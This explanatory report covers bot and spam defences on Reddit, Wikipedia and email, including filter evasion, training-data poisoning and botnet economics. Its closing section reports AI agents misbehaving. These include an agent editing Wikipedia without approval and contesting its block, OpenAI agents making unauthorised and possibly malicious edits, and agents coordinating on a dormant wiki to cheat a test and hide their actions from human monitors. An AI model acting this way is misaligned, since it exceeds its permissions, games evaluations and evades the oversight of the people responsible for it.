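A wrong entry on BotDefense's list could shut an innocent person out of thousands of forums, whereas a bad AutoModerator rule affects only one. BotDefense heard appeals and, when one succeeded, lifted every ban it had placed on the account. About four accounts a month were cleared this way, equal to 0.04% of the 10,070 accounts added in January 2023. The true error rate could be much higher, because many people never appeal, particularly if they can open a new account in a minute, and the volunteers who judged the appeals also ran the list.

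BotDefense relied heavily on Pushshift, an independent archive of Reddit posts and comments. By 2019 Pushshift held 651 million posts and 5.6 billion comments, and it was far easier for outsiders to search than Reddit itself. The volunteers used it to check an account's history and find the original of a stolen post. In spring 2023 Reddit cut off Pushshift's access to new data. BotDefense added 5,517 accounts in May, 45% fewer than in January. BotDefense described January as exceptionally busy, so losing Pushshift probably explains only part of the fall.

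Reddit did have a reason unrelated to bots. According to Reagle's *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* (2023), Pushshift kept posts after their authors had deleted them, required people to opt out separately, and was slow to act on their requests. An archive of deleted posts is useful against bots that delete their posts to avoid detection, but it is troubling for someone who asked for advice about their marriage and later regretted posting it.

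On 1 July 2023, Reddit began charging for large-scale use of its API, the interface through which outside programs read and write on the site. Thousands of subreddits had gone private in protest the month before, as described in CJR's *Reddit goes to war with its volunteer moderators* (2023). BotDefense closed soon afterwards. Its volunteers wrote that they no longer trusted Reddit's assurances and that the people who submitted accounts to them depended on the API, Pushshift and third-party apps. They stopped accepting new accounts at once and planned to stop banning the ones already listed, but promised to handle appeals for at least another 90 days.

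BotDefense closed because it depended on unpaid people and on data that someone else controlled, and it lost both within a few months. Spammers had not found a way around it, and its volunteers said they would rather have been working on the new wave of ChatGPT bots.

A successor called Bot Bouncer now does a similar job, using both automated and human classification. Its code is public. Because it runs on Reddit's developer platform, it doesn't need an outside archive or a paid server, but it depends even more on Reddit.

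### The bots that remained

The closure was part of a wider decline in independent bots, which Sun and colleagues traced from Reddit's first years to 2025. They drew their list from two websites that count how often Reddit users reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to an account, and kept the 3,389 bots with at least ten such votes. They then used a clustering program to group similar bots based on 23 measurements, such as how long a bot usually waited between posts, how varied its vocabulary was and what topics it wrote about.

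This produced 18 types. Some specialise in a subject, such as gaming or politics, and others in a function, such as moderation. The boundaries are blurry. The clusters scored 0.245 on a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means perfectly distinct ones, so another reasonable method might produce 12 types or 25.

The number of active bots peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and began to fall at the start of 2022. Reddit did not announce the API charges until April 2023, so they cannot have started the decline. They did reduce new posts by bots, which fell almost to zero immediately after 1 July 2023 and recovered only partly. All 18 types of bot survived, in much the same proportions as before.

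One bot operator quit after several small problems added up. *Archiving Youtube Timestamp Reddit Bot* (2023) describes a hobby project that had reached the top 100 on one of the ranking sites by September 2022. Then the hosting company Heroku ended its free service, and later Reddit's API went from free to expensive. Heroku's change came too late to explain the start of the decline, but it must have affected many hobbyists. The ranking site, one of the two that Sun and colleagues used, relied on Pushshift and was also in danger of closing. It stopped operating in 2023.

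AutoModerator's activity grew while that of other bots fell. It has written more than 600 million comments and is now about ten times as active as all the other bots in the survey combined. When it is included, bot comments show no overall decline. These figures understate its role because the survey counts only what bots post, not what they remove.

A much larger gap is that the survey covers only bots that people recognised and bothered to rate, most of them helpful. A bot that passes for a person receives no "bad bot" votes, and one that people notice may delete its account before it collects ten. BotDefense's list gives an idea of how many bots the survey leaves out. It held 43 times as many accounts as the survey, and in January 2023 alone BotDefense added three times the survey's total.

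The decline from 2022 is therefore a decline in open, mostly friendly bots. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that there is less automation on Reddit. Language models may have contributed to the apparent fall by making bots harder to recognise. Newer bots have also had less time to collect ten votes, which would make recent years appear to have fewer bots than they did.

Covert activity continues. According to 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026), Reddit says its systems catch about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day and cancel nearly two million inauthentic votes. These are the company's own counts and don't include what its systems missed. Some of the votes may also have come from people rather than bots.

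### Spare capacity and a single owner

Wikipedia coped well when its bot stopped. People noticed and did the work until the bot came back. We don't know how much more spam reached the 3,650 subreddits after BotDefense closed, so we can't directly compare the two sites' results, only their circumstances.

Reddit would have more trouble than Wikipedia in making up for lost automation. If every automated removal had stopped in late 2025, Reddit's moderators would have had to remove 3.2 times as much by hand to keep up. Losing ClueBot NG at its current setting would leave other Wikipedians with about 1.7 times their usual amount to remove. The comparison is a little unfair to Reddit, since its figure covers the loss of every automated tool and Wikipedia's covers the loss of one bot. But Reddit's moderators depend on one tool for much of their automated removal. Sun and colleagues warn that relying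 on a single system run by the platform makes Reddit more vulnerable to outages and attacks than a variety of independent bots would.

AutoModerator is less centralised than its share of activity suggests, because each subreddit writes its own rules, so a bad rule in r/politics does no damage in r/space. But a fault in the program, or a change Reddit made to it, would affect both.

Like the bots on Reddit, ClueBot NG depends on one owner. It runs on servers that the Wikimedia Foundation provides to volunteers and could in principle withdraw. During the 2011 outages, however, editors lost only the bot. They could still see every change and its history, and Huggle still worked. In 2023, Reddit's decisions affected the archive, the API and the outside apps that many moderators used, all within a few months. The people who might have filled in for BotDefense were losing their own tools at the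 same time.

Backup defences protect a site only if they can fail separately. Suppose two defences are each down 5% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down only 0.25% of the time. If both fail exactly when a shared data service fails, both are down 5% of the time, and the second defence adds no protection against an outage.

Reddit is moving further towards a single platform for apps. The Next Web reports that it will gradually restrict new requests for API access and expects outside apps to move to its developer platform. It is offering a $1 million programme to help developers make the change. Automated accounts must also register and identify themselves. These changes help Reddit check who runs each app and stop any that misbehave, much as Wikipedia's approval process allows. But if Reddit changed its terms again, a bot such as Bot Bouncer would have nowhere else to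 run.

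## How spammers and spam filters adapted to each other

No company owns email the way Reddit owns its forums. Anyone can run a mail server and send messages to any address, so stopping spam (unwanted bulk email) fell mainly to whoever received it. Early filters classified messages by their wording, which spammers could easily change. Later defences made it harder to send spam or to collect money from it.

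### How a Bayesian filter scores a message

The first filters looked for words such as "Viagra" and "unsubscribe". But legitimate messages sometimes contained the same words, and spammers quickly switched to spellings like "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe" (MCPmag, *Understanding Bayesian Analysis*, 2003).

A Bayesian filter learns which words distinguish spam from legitimate mail by using messages that people have already sorted. The programmer Paul Graham popularised the method in August 2002 in his essay "A Plan for Spam". In Graham's tests the filter missed 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones, as Willison noted in *A plan for spam* (2002). The idea dated from 1998, but the early filters blocked more legitimate mail than most people would accept. Graham explains in *Better Bayesian Filtering* that the better of two filters from that year caught only 92% of spam and blocked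 1.16% of legitimate mail.

The filter calculates the odds that a message is spam:

O = O₀ × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here O₀ is the odds that a message is spam before the filter reads it, usually the past ratio of spam to legitimate mail. Each word in the message has its own r, which is the share of spam containing the word divided by the share of legitimate mail containing it. A word found in 10% of spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail has an r of 20.

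Multiplying the ratios treats the words as independent, which they are not. "Credit" and "card" tend to appear together, so the filter counts much of the same evidence twice. People call the method "naive" Bayes because of this assumption, but the method still worked well on early spam.

Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so O₀ = 1. A message contains one suspicious word with a ratio of 20, which makes the odds 20 to 1, or a 95% chance of spam. The spammer then adds three innocent words, each with a ratio of 0.3. The odds fall to 20 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.54, or a 35% chance, so the message gets through a filter that blocks anything above even odds.

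Most filters block a message only when the odds that it is spam are better than even, because losing a real message is worse than seeing an advertisement. This makes them easier to evade. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave its filter 1 point for each correct decision, took away 1 for each spam message it delivered, and took away 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocked. With a penalty of 10, blocking scores better on average than delivering only when the odds exceed (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5. Two innocent words are then enough to get the spammer's message through, since they lower its odds to 20 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.8. With a penalty of 100, the threshold is 50.5, and the message gets through with no added words.

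### How retraining helps, and how spammers can exploit it

Retraining the filter on recent spam counters this tactic. Suppose one of the innocent words is "meeting", which appears in 10% of legitimate mail and 3% of spam. If spammers add it to just 7% of their messages, it will appear in nearly 10% of all spam, and its ratio will rise from 0.3 to about 0.98. If the same happens to the other two words, the example message will score 20 × 0.98³ = 18.8 and the filter will block it again.

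Each trick therefore works until many spammers use it and users have reported enough examples for the filter to learn from. Spammers can then choose three different words. They also broke up suspicious words with punctuation or replaced them with synonyms. Some used programs that reworded every copy, so that no two recipients got the same text.

Retraining also lets attackers damage the filter. An attacker can send messages containing thousands of ordinary words. When the filter learns that these messages are spam, it starts to count those words against legitimate mail, and it may make so many mistakes that its owner switches it off. One defence is to test how each new training message affects the filter's accuracy and discard those that seriously reduce it.

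A spam filter can reduce what spammers earn even when it fails to block their messages. Spammers disguise words to get past the filter, and a buyer then has to recognise what "V1agra" means and still trust the seller.

### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest between spammer and filter as a two-player game to study how much the filter could gain by anticipating the spammer's changes instead of reacting to them.

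The filter chooses which features of a message to check and how to classify it. In principle it pays for each feature it checks, although for email that cost is close to zero. The spammer can alter spam but not other people's legitimate mail. In the simplest version, the spammer pays 1 point for each added word and earns 20 for each message that gets through, so it is worth adding up to about 20 words. The main version has three moves:

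1. The filter learns its word ratios from mail that nobody has tampered with.
2. For each message that the filter would block, the spammer finds the cheapest changes that would get it delivered, and makes them if they cost less than delivery would earn.
3. The filter looks at each altered message and works out which other spam messages the spammer could have turned into it. It then adds their probability to its estimate.

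To see why the last move helps, suppose that past mail includes 54 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones with the same wording as the padded message above. The odds that the message is spam are then 0.54, as before. If the filter also counts 500 other spam messages that spammers are likely to reword to match, the odds become 554 to 100, or 5.54, just above the blocking threshold of 5.5.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The table shows the results when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message is 10.

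| What the spammer does | Spam missed by an ordinary Bayesian filter | Spam missed by a filter that anticipates the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 94 | Not tested |
| Adds words, at the same cost each | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words to spam defeated the ordinary filter completely. Designing the filter to anticipate this attack restored roughly its earlier performance, without making it block more legitimate mail. This helped less against replacing words with synonyms, perhaps because synonyms remove suspicious words without adding padding that gives the spam away.

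These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and payoffs and that the spammer knows every ratio the filter uses, which is rarely true outside an experiment. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called perfect knowledge of the filter unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough to evade it anyway. For instance, a spammer can open an account with an email provider, send it test messages and see which ones arrive. The model also assumes that nobody has tampered with the training mail, but attackers can do so by sending messages stuffed with ordinary words.

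The model assumes that spammers always make the best move. Under this assumption, no spammer would send an obvious spam message that could easily have been disguised, so the filter treats such a message as legitimate and delivers it. This helped in the experiment because some legitimate messages looked like spam, but a real filter that worked this way would also deliver spam from every spammer who didn't bother to disguise it. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that real opponents often play badly.

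When the game continued for many rounds, it never settled. The spammer added the words most typical of legitimate email, then dropped them once the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate email. After the words disappeared from spam, the filter began to treat them as signs of legitimate email again, so the spammer went back to them. The filter's score alternated between two values. In every round it did much better than a filter that ignored the spammer, but it had to keep adapting to maintain that advantage.

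### What 350 million spam emails earned in 2008

Since rewording took so little effort, spammers could continue as long as a tiny fraction of recipients bought something. To find out how many did, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely), and reported the results in *Spamalytics*. Storm's master servers sent instructions through intermediate computers, called proxies, to the "workers" that sent the spam. The researchers ran eight proxies and changed the links in the instructions that passed through them. Recipients who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy, which recorded what they tried to buy and then showed an error page. Storm would have sent the same emails anyway, so the study added no spam.

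| Stage of the pharmacy campaign, over 26 days | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Emails that workers had orders to send | 347.6 million |
| Emails that receiving mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

The 28 orders amounted to one sale for every 12.4 million emails. They brought in $2,731.88, or about $7.86 per million emails. Hiring someone to send spam cost a little under $80 per million at the time, ten times what the sales brought in. A spammer advertising for someone else's pharmacy would have kept only about half of that revenue.

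Kanich and colleagues suggest that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves, which would have let them avoid paying the market price for sending spam. The pharmacy emails went to much the same addresses as the emails that spread Storm, and only the owners had a reason to send the latter. The emails that spread Storm were also far more successful than the pharmacy emails. About one person in 265,000 downloaded and ran a fake postcard viewer, so spam could help replace the computers that the botnet lost.

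The researchers estimated that they had handled about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, which implied revenue of around $3.5 million a year if the campaign ran continuously. With only 28 sales, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about $2.3 million to $5 million, and the 1.5% estimate adds further uncertainty. Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their sales rate to other campaigns.

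The result still shows that the margin could be narrow. Spam could be profitable when a botnet lowered the cost of sending enough to make up for nearly every message failing, but a spammer who paid the market rate would have lost money.

### Judging the sender instead of the text

Rewording a message doesn't hide the address of the computer that sent it, so many mail servers check a blacklist of internet addresses that have recently sent spam. The list that Kanich and colleagues monitored held four to six million addresses at a time. After a Storm worker appeared on the list, most of the domains it wrote to accepted less of its mail. Some of that drop may have had other causes, such as filters learning to recognise the campaign.

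Blacklists also stopped spammers from sending everything from a few servers of their own, so spammers began using hijacked home and office computers with clean records. According to Kanich and colleagues, this drove the creation of large botnets, which the blacklists' designers presumably did not want.

A blacklist cannot tell whether a message that claims to come from a bank really does. Three standards now deal with this:

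- SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as bank.example, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. It checks a return address that readers normally do not see.
- DKIM adds a digital signature, which the receiving server checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
- DMARC requires the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the visible "From" line. It also lets the owner ask other servers to reject messages that fail.

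Authentication shows which domain sent a message, not whether its owner is honest. A spammer can register a new domain for a dollar or so and pass all three checks. But authentication lets a receiving server keep a record of each domain's behavior, even if the sender moves to another computer. Servers treat senders with no history cautiously, so new domains face the problem Friedman and Resnick described for cheap pseudonyms.

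Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use all three standards and offer an easy way to unsubscribe. Google applies its rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, and tells them to keep spam reports below 0.3% of messages, or 15 per 5,000. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer email services in 2025. A campaign that emails millions of strangers would struggle to meet these conditions, though an honest newsletter usually can.

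Network takedowns targeted the servers that controlled botnets. In November 2008, internet companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers included the operators of several large botnets. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost immediately, then returned to about its old level within months. The botnets' operators still had their customers, software and address lists, and they could rent servers elsewhere.

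### Cutting off payment

The researchers who studied Storm next looked for a part of the spam business that would be harder to replace. In late 2010 they collected nearly a billion web links from spam and visited enough of the sites to cover 98% of the links. They traced the sites selling medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software to 45 sales programmes, in which spammers earn a commission for bringing in customers while the organisers run the shop and collect the money. The researchers then placed 120 orders, 56 of which went through, and used their card records to see which banks had received the payments.

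Buyers almost always received their goods. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that three banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis handled payments for 95% of the products advertised. The figure covers only the three types of goods, which accounted for 38% of the links, and assumes that every site in a programme used the same bank. A spammer could replace a blocked domain name in minutes for a few dollars, but setting up a new account for card payments took days or weeks.

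Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the banks would end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. A partial test came soon afterwards, when owners of well-known brands began making their own test purchases and complaining to Visa and Mastercard, which could fine a bank that kept the seller as a customer. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes over two years and compared payment accounts that drew complaints with those that did not.

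After an account stopped working, the researchers tried to buy from the same programme again. If there had been no complaint, 36% of the next orders went through the same bank and 45% through a different one. After a complaint, 10% went through the same bank and 69% through a different one. Changing banks was expensive because a bank often held back a tenth of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds. The seller could lose all of that money, which McCoy and colleagues say could exceed $1 million.

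Complaints did not close many more programmes overall. The researchers could no longer buy anything in 21% of cases where an account had drawn complaints, compared with 18% of cases where it had not. The difference was larger for pirated software, at 6 of 16 accounts with complaints and 8 of 44 without, but these numbers are small.

Other evidence suggests that the pirated software business did collapse. Microsoft began a campaign of complaints in November 2011, and McCoy and colleagues describe a major software company pursuing each new account that the sellers opened. One participant wrote on a Russian-language forum that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for pirated software. Savage (2013), who worked on both the Storm and payment studies, later said that 90% of programmes had folded. The complaints may not fully explain the collapse, because a Latvian bank that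 several of these sellers used also failed in November 2011, for unrelated reasons.

Pharmacies had more money and more ways to adapt, and faced less thorough enforcement. Some kept accounts at several banks. Fourteen programmes phoned new customers to check their details, which made test purchases harder. One person who advertised for them still complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

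Payment pressure worked when the seller needed card payments from willing customers. It has little effect on phishing, in which a message tricks people into giving away their passwords, because the victim never buys anything.

### Email spam in 2025 and 2026

The security company Kaspersky (2026) estimates from the traffic its products handle that spam made up 44.99% of the world's email in 2025. Its figure for 2011 was about 80%. Spammers are not necessarily sending less, since the share also drops when people and companies send more legitimate mail. Kaspersky's products detected over 144 million malicious or potentially unwanted email attachments in 2025, 15% more than in 2024.

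Phishing has been steadier. APWG, an industry group that tracks it, counted 3.76 million phishing sites in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, the number of phishing email campaigns it recorded fell by 44%, but phishing sites fell by only 4%. Criminals may have run fewer but larger campaigns, or reached more of their victims by text message and social media.

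Far less spam reaches people than these totals suggest. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If every provider did as well, then of 100,000 emails sent, about 45,000 would be spam and 45 of those would reach an inbox, alongside 55,000 legitimate messages. Google is describing its own product, and its figure probably leaves out some spam that neither the filter nor the recipient recognised. Smaller providers may do much worse.

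Researchers at Columbia University, working with the security company Barracuda, estimated that by April 2025 language models wrote about half of the spam in Barracuda's data. The share was only about 14% for messages in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. The estimates rely on software that sometimes makes mistakes in detecting machine-written text, and they cover only messages that Barracuda had already identified as unwanted.

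Bulk spammers would probably do better to have a model write a few thousand versions of an email than a new one for every recipient. Suppose a cheap model charges 30 cents per million tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word) and each email takes 300 tokens. A million unique emails would then cost $90 to write, more than ten times what Storm's pharmacy earned per million. A criminal who hopes to steal thousands of dollars from each victim can easily afford to have a model write every email separately.

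Fluent, varied text weakens the original Bayesian approach, because ordinary words are about as common in spam as in legitimate mail, which puts their ratios close to 1. The same formula still works with other evidence. Suppose a message's words all have ratios of 1, but a domain registered yesterday is 30 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and a link to a site nobody has visited before is 5 times as common. The formula multiplies these ratios, so if the odds start even, a message with both features has 150 to 1 odds of being spam.

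Researchers are also testing language models as filters. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) used real emails to generate 23,100 new ones of varying length and content, each labelled as phishing, spam or valid. They tested how well two language models classified these emails, first from the subject and text alone and then with the sender, links and attachments added. The comparison is useful because a spammer can keep rewriting the text but still needs a sending address and, usually, something for the victim to click. A large model costs much more to run than a table of word ratios, however, so a provider would probably save it for messages that cheaper checks cannot classify.

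### Why good filters did not end spam

When Graham's filter was new, 45 spam messages arrived each day and only about one a week got past it. Graham (2002) predicted in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* that spammers would give up if everyone had filtering this good. More than two decades later, many people have it, and spam is still nearly half of all email.

Sending spam is cheap, so if a filter halves the number of messages that arrive, a spammer with a botnet can send twice as many. Kanich and colleagues say that filters forced spammers to send even more. Filters therefore protected readers much better than they protected the network, which still had to carry and sort the rejected mail.

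Another reason is that protection was uneven. According to Graham's *Plan for Spam FAQ*, written after the method had become popular, most commercial filters for mail servers still relied on fixed rules. In the Storm study's test accounts in 2008, Gmail put about one pharmacy email in 14,600 into the inbox, while a filter that the researchers' department had bought let through one in 760. If every recipient had been as well protected as the Gmail accounts, only about 24,000 of the 348 million emails would have reached an inbox. Nearly half of those recipients would have had to click to produce the site's 10,522 visits, so most of the visitors probably had weaker filters, or none.

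This is good evidence that moving to large providers helped, because it put more people behind strong filters. Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail together accounted for only about a sixth of the addresses that Storm targeted. A large provider also learns about new campaigns faster, and after a few users report one, it can block the remaining copies for everyone else, much as a single BotDefense listing protected thousands of subreddits. A small mail server could not have made the world's newsletters adopt DMARC, because senders would have ignored the requirement.

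It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from concentration, since authentication, better classifiers and payment pressure arrived over the same years. For most users, though, spam has become a minor nuisance. To keep it that way, providers must constantly retrain their filters and process huge amounts of mail that nobody will read. Users still have to check their spam folders for legitimate messages.

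Concentration has also given a few companies a great deal of power over who can send email. A small organisation that runs its own server has to meet their conditions, and it can lose touch with a large share of its recipients if one of these companies wrongly treats its messages as spam. Attackers benefit too, because a message that gets past Gmail's filter once may reach hundreds of millions of other accounts until Google notices.

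## AI agents that edit and post like people

Older bots tended to act fast, post often and repeat themselves, and most defences look for at least one of these habits. An AI agent doesn't need any of them. It can make a few edits a day, write each one afresh and answer politely when somebody asks what it is doing. In the best-documented cases on Wikipedia and Reddit, the activity came to light because volunteers recognised the writing or the people responsible admitted it, not because automated defences exposed it.

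### What the older defences look for

Wikipedia's norm for bots is at most 20 edits a minute. An agent that makes ten edits a day is 2,880 times slower than that. A thousand such agents would together make 10,000 edits a day, or about seven a minute, and a per-account rate limit would not catch any of them.

Tests for repetition have a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues' detector for Steemit relies on bots reusing a template, but a language model can write every post from scratch. ClueBot NG compares edits with past vandalism, such as insults typed in capitals, so it may miss a tidy new article with real citations.

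High volume was a good sign of abuse partly because each message earned so little that spammers had to send many, as with Storm's pharmacy emails. But someone who wants to keep one article on Wikipedia or win one argument on Reddit can do it with very few posts. Until recently, they had to write those posts themselves or pay someone else to.

Some Wikipedia editors think their existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covers AI agents, according to *TomWikiAssist*, an article on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia. Others reply that an agent can match a person's pace. The rule may well apply to an agent that edits at that pace, but editors can't enforce it until they notice the agent.

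### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several new ones. The Wikipedian judged one of these, about the prediction site Long Bets, to be a competent summary that could have passed a casual review. But volunteers check every new article, and they recognised the style as a language model's and flagged the article on 6 March.

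Soon afterward, the account disclosed that it was an AI agent. It ran on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, through OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act on its own. The agent wrote on its user page that it took responsibility for the accuracy of its work, but Wikipedia's bot policy holds the operator responsible, and the operator had not asked for approval. The new articles also broke a guideline of 24 November 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), against using language models to generate articles from scratch.

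One editor then posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped posting. Another editor blocked the account.

Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the account posted on its talk page, where blocked users can normally still write. In case the agent was still running, the editor asked what it had been for. The agent replied at length the next day and named the person it said was its operator. TomWikiAssist (2026) wrote in a blog post, *The Interrogation*, that the operator had set a general direction, the agent had chosen the articles, and the operator had not reviewed the edits before they went live.

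An editor posted the string again, but this time it had no effect. The agent wrote a formal complaint about that editor on its own talk page, objecting to the word "clanker", an insult for robots, and calling the string harassment. It also argued that asking who ran the account was an attack on a private individual. The block kept it from posting on the administrators' noticeboard, so it asked any uninvolved editor to take the complaint there. Wikipedia then removed its access to the talk page too.

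The agent moved to other sites. *The Interrogation*, dated 12 March, calls the block fair and objects to the questions that followed, but leaves out the complaint. The agent also posted about the dispute on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

The Wikipedian reports that the editor whom the agent had accused searched the operator's public code to find out why the string had stopped working, and found evidence of a change between the two attempts. The operator had not answered The Wikipedian's questions, so this explanation rests on one editor's reading of the code, though it fits the timing well.

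The agent may have done less by itself than its blog suggests. Gizmodo reported that its operator said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, and that he called the ban an overreaction. Writing in Wikipedia's community newspaper, Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier thought that a human who had set everything up was probably controlling the account (*Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down*, 2026). Some editors suspected a hoax, but one of them pointed out that this made no practical difference, since they would treat an agent and a person pretending to be one the same way.

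The agent's speed is also in dispute. The agent wrote that it had been "editing at scale", while The Wikipedian says it edited at a human pace and volume. The Wikipedian's description fits the known facts better, because the agent names only three articles as its own.

The string failed because it acted on the agent's software, which the operator could change in an afternoon. Wikipedia's own software enforced the block, so it worked whether the account belonged to an agent, a person or both. However, the operator can open another account.

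On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was adding AI-written text to a range of articles. It disguised where its connections came from and ignored warnings. It did not argue when editors confronted it, and they blocked it. The Wikipedian considers neither agent sophisticated or hard to catch. This is somewhat reassuring, but it could also be because editors detect only the clumsy agents.

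### The rule of March 2026

Wikipedia editors had been arguing about AI-written text for months. A discussion specifically about agents opened in mid-February and had drawn more than 140 comments by the time The Wikipedian wrote about it. Reactions ranged from calm to a prediction that AI would destroy the project.

Wikipedia editors then accepted a stricter rule on 20 March, by 40 votes to 2, according to Maiberg's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair mentions only a discussion of more than 40 editors, which is consistent with that total. Maiberg's date and count are the best available, but neither appears in Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models. The exact count has little formal importance because Wikipedia settles such discussions by weighing arguments as well as numbers. Maiberg also calls the rule a policy, but on Wikipedia it is a guideline, which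 editors should generally follow but which allows exceptions.

The November guideline covered only new articles. The new guideline prohibits using a language model to generate or rewrite any article content. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. Separate guidance covers translations from other language editions.

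TomWikiAssist had therefore broken the rules before they became stricter, and the change mainly closed a gap in the rules on edits to existing articles. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the change, told Adair that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and do more damage than a person using the same model. A written rule lets editors remove AI-written passages without first showing that each one is bad, though it doesn't slow such an agent down.

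The guideline also warns that some people write like language models, and that style alone does not justify sanctions. A rough calculation supports this caution. Researchers at Princeton University estimated that AI helped create about 5% of a sample of new articles from August 2024. Suppose a reviewer recognises 80% of the articles written with AI and wrongly suspects 2% of the others. Among 1,000 new articles, the reviewer would suspect 40 of the 50 written with AI and 19 of the 950 written without it, so nearly a third of the suspicions would be false.

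Since December 2025, a software filter has helped by logging edits that may contain AI-generated text. In September 2026, English Wikipedia's editing page began to warn people who paste text that still carries hidden data from a chatbot. The warning should catch careless humans, but an agent that sends its edits directly to the site instead of pasting text into the editing page would probably never see it.

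### OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia sites

TomWikiAssist had announced itself, but the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, had to search for the next agents. On 5 October 2026, it published the results of an investigation into agents it believes OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had been running. Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer, said the team started looking after reading reports of similar activity elsewhere (Muncaster, 2026, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*).

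The Wikimedia Foundation found edits that AI agents had made without asking permission, according to a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Almost all the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, where people practise editing, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool. The foundation believes these few were potentially malicious and meant to make the tool collect data from other websites. Agents also tried and failed to misuse Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the foundation hosts.

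The agents generated far more traffic than edits. They made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets people search Wikipedia's shared database. The foundation says this "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the service in May.

It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data, or that agents had used its sites to coordinate. Some agents had written notes about their tasks, but apparently no others acted on them. OpenAI did not dispute the findings. Its spokesperson said the company appreciated them and was helping to analyse the activity, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026).

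The edits did little or no harm to Wikipedia's readers, but they burdened the people who had to investigate. The foundation said it was worried about how hard it had been to find the activity and identify who was behind it. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports its view that many smaller sites would lack the resources for such an investigation. The foundation asked AI companies, at a minimum, to make their agents easy to identify so that site owners can choose how to deal with them. Wikipedia already asks the same of hobbyists who run bots that fix links.

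### More than 15,000 edits on a dormant wiki

A month before the foundation's statement, news broke of much heavier editing by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that anyone could edit. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, but AI agents made more than 15,000 over roughly two months in 2026.

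Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explains that the agents had been working on a web research test. They turned the wiki into a message board. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that they used it to trade tips on cheating on the test and hiding their actions from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

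Counts vary with what people include. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the researchers counted about 17,000 suspected agent edits on DseWiki and 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined. The operator's identity is more certain here than in the Wikimedia case because OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, in a statement reported by Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

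Together, these agents made 15,000 edits in two months, or about 250 a day, one every six minutes. That is more than people would make, but the edits were spread over many accounts, so a speed limit on each account might still have missed them. A much simpler alert to the owner after the first 50 edits in a day would have worked, with almost no false alarms, because the wiki normally gets two edits a year.

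### Does patrolling explain the difference?

Wikipedia has volunteers who check new articles and bots that check edits within seconds, while DseWiki had almost nobody patrolling it. Patrolling probably would have prevented a repeat of DseWiki on Wikipedia, since thousands of strange messages on article pages could hardly have lasted there for weeks. But it may not be why the agents didn't settle on Wikipedia.

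There is little evidence that it did so, however. Almost all the edits Wikimedia found were in sandboxes, where strange test edits are normal and patrollers have little reason to look closely. The foundation connected the edits to OpenAI only when it searched for them after the news about other sites. Patrollers may have seen some of them earlier without realising what they were.

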